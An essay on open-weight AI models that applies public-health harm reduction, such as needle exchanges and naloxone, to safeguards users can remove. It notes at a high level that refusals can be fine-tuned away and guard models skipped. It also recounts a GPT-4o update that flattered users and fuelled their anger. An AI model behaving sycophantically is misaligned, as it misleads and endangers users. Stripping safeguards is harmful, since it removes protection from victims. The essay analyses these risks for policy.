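# Harm reduction for AI models whose users can remove the safeguards

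## What a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published open-weight language models. Closed models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, stay on servers their developers control, and people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The best closed models are only months ahead of the best open-weight ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

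Releasing a model's weights has benefits. A clinic can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and local developers can adapt it to a minority language or a specialised task, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts. Outside researchers can examine the model's inner workings. Release also spreads control of the technology beyond a few large firms, which the policy researcher Elizabeth Seger considers the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

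In exchange, the developer loses most of the ways AI companies limit the harm people do with their models. This is because of what the download contains.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Training gradually adjusts them until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights. Training it was expensive, taking 2.1 million hours of processor time on specialised chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The resulting file is only about 65 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory stick and costs almost nothing to copy. The smaller model takes up about 14 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

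Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, because their developers do not release the training data and training code. But the weights are enough to run or change a model.

A language model learns most of what it knows from an enormous body of text, which for gpt-oss was trillions of word fragments. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company shapes a model's behaviour after the initial training. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then rates responses the model produces and adjusts the weights to make highly rated ones more likely.

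This later training teaches the model to refuse requests that the developer judges harmful, such as a request for help with a crime. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so the download contains no separate safeguard that the developer could strengthen. Anyone who has those numbers can continue training them for other ends. Removing the refusals costs little compared with making the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already made thousands of these stripped models.

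### The controls that a hosting company has

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the model runs on the company's servers and only the answer comes back. The company therefore has access to every exchange and can screen requests, add its own instructions, hold back an answer or close an account. Anthropic, for example, runs automated systems that check requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work.

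A downloaded model runs on the user's machine, so prompts don't have to go to the developer. A program loads the weights into memory and does the calculations there, without an internet connection if necessary. OpenAI's help page tells users that the company does not receive the data they send to gpt-oss models on their own hardware. According to AISI, developers of closed models can limit misuse by detecting and disrupting it, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. It concludes that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are released. Some weaker versions of them do remain, as the comparison below shows for a copy on a private machine.

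| Control | While the company hosts the model | After the company releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company can search requests and answers for patterns of misuse. | It cannot see private use. It can study altered versions that people post in public. |
| Blocking accounts | The company can shut out a user who breaks the rules. | A private copy needs no account. |
| Filters | The company decides which checks every request must pass. | The person running the model decides. |
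| Patches | The company changes the model for everyone at once. | The company can publish a better version, which users may ignore. |
| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off. | The company can take down its own download page. Existing copies go on working. |

Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting firm instead of owning the hardware. OpenAI arranged for more than a dozen platforms and software makers, including Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS, to support gpt-oss at launch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). A host can monitor, filter and block its customers' use of a model, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. But the original developer cannot compel the host to do so, and a customer who dislikes the host's rules can switch to another host or download the weights and run the model themselves.

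A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards, and this makes every other loss from the release permanent. Every copy is complete and works without the developer's cooperation, and no register records where the copies are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Bengio and colleagues judge that taking a model down from the popular download sites still puts a significant barrier in the way of many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

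### GPT-4o and gpt-oss

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference. On Thursday 24 April the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's pre-launch tests and a small user trial had mostly looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. By Sunday the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which softened the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from ChatGPT's users.

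OpenAI could take each of these steps because it hosted the model. It noticed the fault because it could observe use on its own servers. It could then fix the fault quickly by changing the system prompt, and completely by changing which weights the servers ran.

OpenAI has none of these powers over gpt-oss. It knew this beforehand and postponed the release in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The model card warns that determined attackers could train the refusals away, after which OpenAI could neither add protections nor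 revoke access. By March 2026, the larger model was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, according to Casper and colleagues.

This comparison doesn't imply that gpt-oss had a fault like GPT-4o's. If it had, OpenAI would probably have learned of the problem late, from complaints on public forums or through its online report form. It could then have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Some would have switched, but others would have kept the old file out of habit, because a product depended on it, or because they preferred it. So nearly all the protection a developer can provide for an open-weight model has to be in place on the day of release.

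### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the harm people do with a model or the harm it does to them. Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards by stage of work, from choosing the training data to tracking models after release, which suits a developer planning a project. Sorting safeguards by location is more useful for judging what a user can undo, and OpenAI's open models have them in four places.

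OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of gpt-oss's training data. Such filtering aims to prevent the model from learning that material. A user who wants the missing knowledge has no safeguard to switch off and must supply it from elsewhere.

Some safeguards are part of the model's trained behaviour, such as refusing requests and resisting attempts to trick it. To remove them, a user has to alter the weights or find someone who has already done so. Researchers are trying to make removal harder by improving tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard in the weights survives attempts to train or edit it away. Casper and colleagues don't expect this work to provide absolute protection, since enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. They think practical techniques can at most make harmful changes sufficiently laborious.

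A guard model is a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them. OpenAI offers two for download under the name gpt-oss-safeguard, which judge whether a text breaks a policy written by the operator. Anyone running the main model at home can leave the guard model out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint agenda for research on AI safety, lists users' ability to trivially disable external safeguards among the basic difficulties of open weights.

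OpenAI released gpt-oss with a licence, a usage policy and a model card. A user with bad intentions can ignore all three, and OpenAI will seldom find out. The documents are more useful to people who want to use the model responsibly. For instance, the model card warns businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection OpenAI builds into its hosted products.

### The people who hold the copies

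The risk from users removing a safeguard depends on who those users are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers by their means. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, developed the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

- *Ordinary users* do not change the weights. They run the model with existing software and rely on ready-made ways around its safeguards.
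- *Skilled developers* can modify a model with a single powerful machine and publicly available tools.
- *Professional teams* have the engineering capacity to retrain a model thoroughly and to build larger systems around it.
- *Well-resourced actors* have expertise, private data, money and computing power on the scale of the company that made the model.

A hosting company can try to admit some of these people and keep others out, but a release of weights reaches all of them at once. Tse and colleagues also stress that the tiers interact, since one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download without any special skill. The difficulty of removing a safeguard is therefore a poor guide to how many people will end up using the model without it. Hardware limits misuse somewhat, because the largest models need substantial computing power even to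 run. The framework therefore predicts that misuse of these models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Hardware offers little protection when a model can run on a laptop.

Because the framework is about threats, its tiers leave out the ordinary user who means no harm. This person downloads a model to draft letters, practise a language or ask questions they don't want to send to a company's servers, and doesn't want to remove the safeguards. The risk for them may be a wrong answer about medicines, or a sycophantic one when they are distressed. A skilled programmer may also mean no harm, but fine-tuning a model on ordinary examples for a business purpose can weaken its refusals without the programmer noticing. The programmer's customers then use a model with weaker safeguards than the one the developer released.

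Bengio and colleagues think that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. A developer has to release the same weights to both groups, and nobody knows how many people are in each because the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used.

Experts judge removable safeguards differently depending on which users they have in mind. Casper and colleagues leave content filters off their list of research problems, partly because users can disable them so easily, even though they think such filters can be very valuable to release with a model. Tse and colleagues agree that anyone with the weights can bypass an add-on safeguard, but still credit such safeguards with preventing accidental misuse, deterring unsophisticated actors and giving other developers something to build on. A filter will barely hinder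 a well-funded team intent on harm, but being removable makes it no less useful for people who never try to disable it.

Public health workers have long dealt with people they can neither stop nor supervise. One of their approaches, harm reduction, lowers the damage a risky behaviour does without requiring people to stop. It offers a way to frame the question every developer of an open-weight model faces before release, which is how useful a safeguard is if users can remove it.

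## The principles of harm reduction and how it counts harm

Modern harm reduction grew out of efforts in the 1980s to stop people who injected drugs from infecting one another. In 1980 drug users in Rotterdam founded the Junkiebond, a kind of trade union that pressed officials for methadone, sterile syringes and better housing (Marlatt, 1996, *Harm Reduction*). Amsterdam began exchanging used needles for clean ones in 1984. *Harm reduction in the USA* (Des Jarlais, 2017) says the scheme began because hepatitis B was spreading and a large pharmacy had decided to stop selling syringes to drug users. The city's health service delivered the equipment in bulk once a week, and the users' union handed it out and collected the old needles. As the danger from HIV became clear, the number of needles exchanged rose from 100,000 in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988.

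Liverpool opened its needle exchange in October 1986, in a converted toilet next to the drug clinic. Supplying injecting equipment to drug users was technically illegal, but the head of the drugs squad agreed not to arrest people for carrying needles. Staff accepted false names and recorded only a postcode and a gender. Shapiro reports in *Guerrilla public health* that about 300 people who had never had contact with a drug service came in the first few weeks. One of them injected steroids and thought that only heroin users caught AIDS from needles. After the staff corrected him, he became an outreach worker at his gym.

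### The principles

These schemes share four principles. The most basic is pragmatism. Some people will keep taking the risk whatever anyone tells them, so a policy has to work for them too. Marlatt still sees abstinence as the ideal outcome, but he counts any step towards less harm as progress.

Help should also have a low threshold, meaning that people can get it without first meeting demanding conditions. Amsterdam's low-threshold methadone programmes tolerated continued drug use, while its high-threshold programme took people who were willing to detoxify, according to *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*. For an AI model, a low-threshold safeguard works from the first use, with nothing to install or configure.

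The third principle is respect for people's choices. Providers treat drug users as people with rights and useful knowledge of their own problems, which is why the Junkiebond had a say in how Amsterdam distributed needles.

The last principle is to judge a measure by its results. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter by a US Institute of Medicine committee studying tobacco, distinguishes a policy's aim from its outcome. A policy has a harm-reduction aim if it allows for the behaviour continuing and is meant to lower the total damage. It is harm-reducing only if the total falls, which theory usually can't establish in advance. A ban could turn out to reduce harm more than a clean-needle scheme does.

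### Three ways to lower the total

The psychologist Robert MacCoun distinguishes three strategies for dealing with a risky behaviour. Prevalence reduction lowers the number of people who do it, quantity reduction lowers how much each of them does, and what MacCoun calls micro-harm reduction lowers the average damage each time. MacCoun and the economist Peter Reuter combined them in a formula:

**Total harm = harm per use × use per person × number of people**

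*Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* (MacCoun, 2012) adds that harm per use includes harm to people other than the user, and that calculating the total requires adding up different types of harm, such as illness and crime.

The number of users alone can be a misleading measure of drug harm. In US surveys, the number of people using cocaine fell sharply while cocaine cases in emergency rooms rose sharply. Caulkins and Reuter (1997) explain in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* how both could happen. Fewer than 4% of people who had used cocaine in the past year reported seeking emergency help for their drug use, so the small group at high risk could grow while the much larger group of casual users shrank.

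The opposite mistake is to look only at the most dangerous users. Light drinkers each run a small or moderate risk of an accident, but there are so many of them that they account for almost half the damage from alcohol, according to research cited in *Principles of Harm Reduction*. A developer who thinks only about criminals could similarly overlook a small risk that a great many ordinary users run.

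### The break-even condition

The three terms can affect one another. If a behaviour becomes safer, more people may take it up, and those who already do it may do it more. The formula gives the point at which this increase cancels the gain in safety.

Before a safeguard is added, total harm is harm per use, *H*, times total use, *U*, where total use is use per person times the number of people. If the safeguard lowers harm per use by a fraction *r* and total use rises by a fraction *g*, the new total is (1 − *r*)*H* × (1 + *g*)*U*. Total harm falls only if (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*) is less than 1, or equivalently if *g* is less than *r*/(1 − *r*).

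If a safeguard cuts harm per use by 40%, total use would have to grow by more than two-thirds (0.4/0.6) before the safeguard increased total harm.

| Fall in harm per use | Growth in total use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Tobacco researchers call this relation the risk/use equilibrium, and Kozlowski (2001), in *Applying the risk/use equilibrium*, used it to argue for medicinal nicotine. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* expresses it as a multiplier, 100/(100 − *X*), where *X* is the percentage fall in danger. If a product that kills every user has 100 users, a product that is 90% less dangerous would need 1,000 users to cause as many deaths. The multiplier grows much faster than the reduction in danger, so a change in behaviour can most easily cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard.

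### Risk compensation

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel better protected. A driver with better brakes may go faster and follow the car in front more closely. Compensation can increase total use (*g* in the condition above) and make each use more dangerous, which reduces *r*. A laboratory estimate of *r* will therefore be too high if people become careless once they have the safeguard.

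A safeguard that increases use still reduces total harm if the increase stays below the break-even point. Suppose a safeguard cuts harm per use by 40% and total use grows by 20%. Total harm then falls by 28%. If use grows by 67%, total harm stays the same. Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts this outcome, because it holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk at a personal target level. If use grows by more than 67%, total harm rises. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that car safety rules had increased harm in this way, but later research has refuted his finding.

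Whether people compensate for a safety measure depends partly on what they notice. James Hedlund's review, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), lists four influences: how visible the measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. An open-weight model trained without some hazardous material gives its user little sense of protection, but a label promising that the model checks its answers for safety could encourage the user to stop checking them.

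*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the seat-belt worry to AI and criticises narrow technical fixes that ignore how operators respond to them. Developers can compensate as well. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical argument that safety measures can be dangerous, gives the example of a climber whose chalk lets her get higher before she falls. Similarly, a company that trusts its safeguards might release a more capable model than it otherwise would, so any failure would do more damage.

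### The formula applied to an open-weight model

For an open-weight model, a use is one request or task of a kind that can go wrong. Harm per use is the average damage from all such uses, including the many that cause no damage. Use per person is how often someone gives the model these tasks. The number of people includes those who run private copies and those who rent access from a host.

A developer can limit the number of people by keeping the weights private, but has little control over that number after release. Refusals mainly reduce use, because some people give up when a model refuses. Safer answers and warnings reduce harm per use. Data filtering can reduce use if people stop asking when the model lacks the information they want, or reduce harm per use if they go ahead with poorer information.

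*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks down AI misuse in much the same way. It estimates the risk from cyberattacks using the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Multiplying the last two gives harm per use. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the paper's nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The estimates are tentative, and the paper advises against basing decisions on them, but they give developers no reason to assume that addressing one factor will be enough.

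The comparison also needs a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind those estimates, starts with attackers who make little or no use of AI and then estimates how much risk AI adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a similar test for releases, called marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A safeguard needs a separate comparison between the same release with and without it, and the total harm in each case should include any that moves to another model.

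As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people each ask a downloaded model 20 questions a year about doses of medicine, and one answer in 1,000 leads to a harmful mistake. The developer then trains the model to ask what else the person is taking before it suggests a dose, which cuts the rate of mistakes by 40%.

| Invented situation | Questions a year | Mistakes per 1,000 questions | Harmful mistakes |
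|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 200,000 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Safeguard, same use | 200,000 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Safeguard, use up by 50% | 300,000 | 0.6 | 180 |
| Safeguard, use up by 80% | 360,000 | 0.6 | 216 |
| Safeguard missing for a quarter of questions, same use | 200,000 | 0.7 | 140 |

The last row matters most for removable safeguards. If people put a quarter of the questions to altered copies without the safeguard, and those questions are as risky as the rest, the average harm per use still falls by 30%, but the limit on extra use drops from 67% to 43%.

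However, the people who remove a safeguard may not be typical users. When a law requires seat belts, unsafe drivers may be the least likely to start wearing them. If the people who strip out the medicine safeguard had accounted for half of the mistakes, harm per use would fall by only 20%, and a 25% rise in use would cancel the gain. So a developer needs to estimate how much of the harm comes from people who will keep the safeguard. Their share of the harm could be much smaller than their share of the downloads.

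Nobody has good figures for any of this. Caulkins and Reuter thought that the measures of drug use were poor, even though the US government was spending about $12 million a year on a household survey, and that the measures of harm were worse. They also saw no way to add up harms as different as burglaries and battered children. An open-weight developer is in a weaker position because it can't see private use at all. The break-even condition is useful mainly for checking arguments. If someone claims that a safeguard will backfire, we can ask how much extra use they expect and whether that is plausible.

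The formula also leaves out benefits. In the invented case where use rises by 80%, the model answers 160,000 more questions, nearly all of them without a harmful mistake. Caulkins and Reuter note that most people would not count the pleasures of drug use. Leaving out the benefits of good medical information would be hard to justify, so a safeguard could be worth having even if growth in use raises total harm slightly.

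### Whether the user wants the safeguard

Drug harm reduction mostly protects the person who takes the risk. People who inject drugs have their own reasons to want a clean needle, so nobody has to force one on them. The same self-interest helps protect others, such as their sexual partners. But AI misuse often injures someone other than the user, and the user may then have little or no interest in the safeguard. Four cases show how much of the harm reduction approach applies to AI.

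Some harm is accidental, as when someone takes the wrong dose because a model gave it, or asks a model to tidy a folder and loses their files. These users want the safeguard. Fine-tuning might weaken it without their noticing, or they might remove it because it keeps interrupting ordinary work, but they otherwise have no reason to defeat it. All four principles apply, so the safeguard should be on by default.

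**Harm to oneself.** A person plans to take an illegal drug and asks a model about the dangers. This case is closest to the Liverpool exchange. The person wants to take the drug and survive, so they may welcome a warning about a dangerous combination but not a lecture. A model that only refuses is like a clinic that only treats people who have already stopped, and the person can go elsewhere. Respect for choice has limits, though. Caulkins and Reuter point out that adolescents, people with mental health problems and people who are already addicted may be less able to look after their own interests. Someone in a crisis may also try to get around a safeguard they would have wanted the day before.

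**Careless harm to others.** A small business publishes an app containing code written by a model, without checking whether it exposes customers' data. The owner doesn't object to a safeguard but gains little from it, because the customers bear most of the damage. They will probably keep it only if it doesn't slow them down. Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer, is especially troubling here because the added risk falls on others. Similarly, protecting the people inside a car can encourage driving that endangers pedestrians. The model's developer should therefore make the safeguard as little trouble as possible and count harm to people other than the user when measuring its results.

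Some users want to harm others deliberately, such as a fraudster who wants a model to help empty strangers' bank accounts. The fraudster doesn't want the safeguard and will remove it if that is easier than finding another tool. Respect for the user's choice can't justify helping, because the victims had no choice, and there is no reason to make the service easy for the fraudster to access. The principles of pragmatism and judging by results still apply. Ordinary risk compensation is unlikely, because a safeguard that makes frauds fail doesn't make the fraudster feel protected. However, the fraudster may try more often to make up for the failures.

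Harm reduction can sometimes work on people who intend harm. Some Scottish pubs served drinks in glass that crumbled instead of shattering, which reduced injuries when customers fought with it. This didn't require the fighters' consent because they had to use the pub's glasses. A fraudster, however, can alter an open-weight model or choose another. The nearest equivalent to the safer glass is a model that never learned the harmful ability, though a determined user may still be able to teach it that ability. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments that examine what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Worst-case assessments are also needed because average harm is a poor guide when a single success would be catastrophic.

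### The wrong-message objection

Critics have long argued that making a behaviour safer signals approval of it. In the early 1980s the Institute for the Study of Drug Dependence, a British information service, published a leaflet for teachers and health workers about glue sniffing. Several young people had suffocated, and the leaflet suggested a less dangerous method for those who would do it anyway. The press called it "A Glue Sniffers' Charter", and for a time the institute's government funding was in doubt.

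The same objection shaped US policy for decades. In 1988 Congress barred federal money for syringe exchanges until the health secretary found them safe and effective. Meanwhile, the government refused to fund the research that could show this. The secretary made that finding in 1998, but opposition in Congress kept the ban in place at the time. After an HIV outbreak in rural Indiana in 2015, the government allowed federal money to pay for an exchange's staff and rent but not its needles, a restriction that Des Jarlais calls symbolic.

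MacCoun suggests three questions for opponents of a measure such as needle exchange. Would they still object if it reduced total harm? If so, would they object if it reduced harm without increasing drug use? Would they object to drug use even if it were harmless? Someone who answers no to the first question is making a prediction about behaviour, and the break-even condition shows how large the change would have to be. Most of the increases researchers have found are slight. Someone who answers yes to all three thinks the behaviour is wrong in itself, so evidence about harm won't change their mind.

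MacCoun's surveys suggest that the second kind of objection is common for some behaviours. In a 2004 telephone survey of 1,050 Californians, 86% favoured skateboarding parks with safety equipment, but only 50% favoured clean needles for heroin users. A second survey found that people who rated a behaviour as immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous were more likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer. Even in a small study of mostly liberal graduate students, those asked about heroin preferred harm reduction, while those asked about female genital cutting preferred trying to stop it over offering a largely symbolic alternative. But researchers writing in Scientific American surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that some people morally oppose an activity because of the harm it causes, and accept it more when it becomes safer.

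For open-weight models, the objection that harm reduction signals approval is weak in most cases. Helping someone avoid a medication error doesn't endorse anything society wants to discourage, and a safeguard that makes a fraud fail hardly signals approval of fraud. Advice to people who take illegal drugs raises the same dispute as needle exchange and should get the same answer. The message most likely to do damage is that a model is safe because it comes with safeguards, and a developer can ship the safeguards without claiming that.

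### The complicity objection

A different objection is that the provider takes part in wrongdoing. Cato Unbound's *There’s a lot of agreement around harm reduction* (2019) sympathetically presents the view that people who choose to take drugs should live with the consequences, and that reducing those consequences helps them do something wrong. The essay rejects this view because it may put too much moral weight on whether people are responsible for their own actions. Another reply is that a clean needle removes a risk of infection from an injection that would probably have taken place anyway.

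That second reply depends on whose risk the provider lowers. Advice that helps a burglar avoid arrest lowers the burglar's risk but does nothing for the household, and giving it would be complicity. A safeguard that limits what the household loses helps the victims without making burglary safer for the burglar. Where users mean to injure others, harm reduction for AI can only mean reducing the harm to their victims.

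A harder problem is that an AI developer supplies the model, whereas the Liverpool workers had not supplied the heroin. In this respect the developer looks more like a cigarette company. According to *Principles of Harm Reduction*, light and filter cigarettes seemed less dangerous, but they led more people to smoke and smokers to consume more. The industry's false messages about them left many people suspicious of any safety claim from a manufacturer. The committee concluded that new tobacco products advertised as less harmful should face a special burden of proof. It also suggested a higher standard of proof for harm reduction in general, because the effects of a mistake can be difficult to reverse.

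A company can't reverse the release of a model's weights, but how much evidence a safeguard needs should still depend on whether the company is using it to justify the release. If the company would publish the model anyway, a safeguard that is easy to add needs only modest evidence, provided that it doesn't make users careless or drive them to something worse. A company that publishes a model because of its safeguards needs much stronger evidence. If those safeguards fail, the company has enabled harm that it could have prevented by keeping the weights private.

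## What the public-health record shows

Four kinds of programme aim to make continued opioid use less dangerous. Needle and syringe programmes hand out sterile injecting equipment. Opioid agonist treatment replaces street drugs with a prescribed opioid taken by mouth, such as methadone or buprenorphine. Take-home naloxone programmes give drug users and the people around them a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose. Supervised consumption sites let people inject with trained staff close by.

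In *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos (2024) examined 33 systematic reviews of these and related programmes. They estimated that needle programmes reduced the risk of HIV or hepatitis C infection by 10–40%, and agonist treatment by 50–60%. These estimates are rough because more than half of the reviews were of low or critically low quality. Only two reviews dealt specifically with naloxone and two with supervised consumption, and all four were inconclusive. Few of the reviews measured overdoses or deaths.

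### Needles and agonist treatment

The case for needle programmes is strongest for HIV. One of the better reviews in the overview pooled 12 studies of about 12,000 people. The studies were observational, meaning the researchers didn't decide who got the programme. People who used needle programmes had a 34% lower risk of HIV, although the margin of error just included no effect. In the higher-quality studies, the risk was 58% lower. A similar review of agonist treatment found a 40% or 54% lower risk, depending on the analysis.

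Hepatitis C is a bigger problem than HIV among people who inject drugs, and the evidence on it is more mixed. About 10 million of them have hepatitis C and 1.2 million have HIV, according to *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017). *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (Platt, Minozzi and colleagues, 2017) combined 28 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The table gives its main results. A relative risk of 0.50 means people in the programme had half the risk of people outside it, and the interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

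| Programme | Relative risk of hepatitis C | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agonist treatment alone | 0.50 | 0.40–0.63 |
| Needle programme alone | 0.79 | 0.39–1.61 |
| Agonist treatment with a generous supply of needles | 0.26 | 0.07–0.89 |

The result for needle programmes alone is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or some harm, partly because researchers measured participation in different ways. European studies tended to ask whether people had a sterile syringe for every injection, and those with high coverage had less than half the risk of infection. According to LSHTM's *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks*, North American studies often counted visits to the programme and found little effect. Someone who collects a few needles once a month counts as a visitor but may still reuse or share equipment most of the time.

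Most countries supply far too few needles to expect the European result. The World Health Organization recommends 300 needles a year for each person who injects drugs, but a multinational study cited by Tonin and colleagues found that the actual number was about 33. The study also found that 16 of every 100 people who inject drugs were on agonist treatment, against a target of 40.

The combined result makes sense because the two programmes reduce different terms in the formula for total harm. Agonist treatment mainly lowers the number of injections, and clean needles lower the risk from each one. If the effects were independent, multiplying the two separate results would give a relative risk of about 0.40. The estimate of 0.26 is lower, but its interval is too wide to show that the programmes reinforce each other, or even that the combination beats agonist treatment alone. Other evidence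 also favours the combination. In pooled individual records from six British studies, people with both programmes shared needles 48% less and injected about 20 fewer times a month. Puzhko, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Interventions for Prevention of Common Infections Among Opioid Users*, judged the evidence against hepatitis C sufficient for the combination but only tentative for agonist treatment alone.

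The review *Needle exchange programs for the prevention of hepatitis C virus infection* (Davis, Daily and colleagues, 2017) found only six suitable studies, with 2,437 participants, and their results conflicted. In Tacoma, Washington, 5 of 20 people with hepatitis C had used the exchange, compared with 19 of 26 people in the comparison group, which suggests strong protection. But in the pooled studies that measured infection over time, exchange users became infected at about twice the rate of other people.

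Clean needles are unlikely to have caused those infections. A better explanation is that the people who go to an exchange differ from those who don't. Someone who injects several times a day has more reason to go, and was already more likely to catch the virus, so the exchange looks worse than it is. The bias can make the exchange look better instead if careful people are the keenest to get clean needles. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, such as age or how often people inject, but some differences always remain.

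A randomised trial would solve this problem by assigning people to the programme at random. Platt and colleagues found no such trials for hepatitis C, and there probably won't be any. Davis and colleagues consider it highly unethical to deny people clean needles for an experiment.

### Preventing deaths from overdose

People who overdose on opioids lose consciousness and may stop breathing, so they usually can't give themselves naloxone. Take-home naloxone programmes therefore train friends, relatives and other drug users to recognise an overdose and give the medicine. Between 1996 and 2010, US programmes trained more than 50,000 people, who reversed over 10,000 overdoses, according to *Overdose rescues by trained and untrained participants and change in opioid use*.

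Naloxone clearly works as a medicine. In one review covered by Tonin and colleagues, bystanders reversed the overdose in 2,249 of 2,336 uses (96%). That figure overstates how many lives naloxone saved, since some of these people would have survived anyway and programmes may never hear about failed rescues. It also doesn't show how often a kit is at hand when someone overdoses. Another review estimated that bystanders use only about 9% of kits within three months.

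Better evidence comes from 19 communities in Massachusetts that had a persistent overdose problem. Researchers followed death rates from 2002 to 2009, before and after the communities introduced naloxone training. Deaths fell after the training began, and fell more where more people had taken part, according to *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder*. This pattern is harder to attribute to other causes than a simple difference between places with and without a programme. But the training was not randomly assigned, and communities that trained more people may also have done more to reduce overdoses in other ways.

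A later study covered all 351 cities and towns in the state. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* reports that communities where pharmacies began supplying naloxone without an individual prescription saw opioid death rates fall over time relative to other communities.

Supervised consumption sites also have someone present who can respond to an overdose. The evidence for them is promising but thin. In one of the two reviews in the overview, four of five studies found fewer overdose deaths or injuries, six of seven found that more people entered drug treatment, and five of seven found no change in crime or public nuisance. These counts don't show how large the benefits were. The studies also compared the sites with different alternatives and measured different outcomes, so neither review could combine them into a single estimate.

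### The dispute over naloxone laws

If naloxone makes an overdose less likely to kill, people might take more opioids or stronger ones. The best-known evidence for this form of risk compensation is *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, by the economists Doleac and Mukherjee (2018). US states had passed laws at different times that made naloxone easier to get, for example by letting pharmacies supply it to anyone. They compared changes in outcomes in cities where a law had taken effect with changes elsewhere over the same months. This method removes the effect of permanent differences between places, but it gives the right answer only if outcomes in the two groups would have changed similarly without the laws.

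In one study, researchers estimated that naloxone access laws increased opioid-related emergency visits by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%, with no average effect on deaths. In the Midwest, they found a 14% increase in opioid deaths. They interpreted this as a sign that people were using opioids more often and in more potent forms because naloxone made overdoses less likely to kill them.

Even if these figures are right, they don't measure risk compensation alone. A person whom naloxone saves may go on using drugs, and may overdose or steal again. Doleac and Mukherjee say they can't separate this effect of survival from a change in behaviour.

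Emergency visits are also a poor measure of how many overdoses occur. Critics quoted by the health writer Jan Greene pointed out that people given naloxone are supposed to go to the hospital, so visits could rise while the number of overdoses stayed the same. Another problem is that the study measured laws rather than naloxone itself. Baltimore's health commissioner, Leana Wen, objected that passing a law doesn't immediately give everyone easy access to the medicine, according to Baltimore City Health Department's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018). Doleac and Mukherjee had no local figures on naloxone supply for most of the country, so they used Google searches for naloxone as a substitute, and these rose by 7% after the laws.

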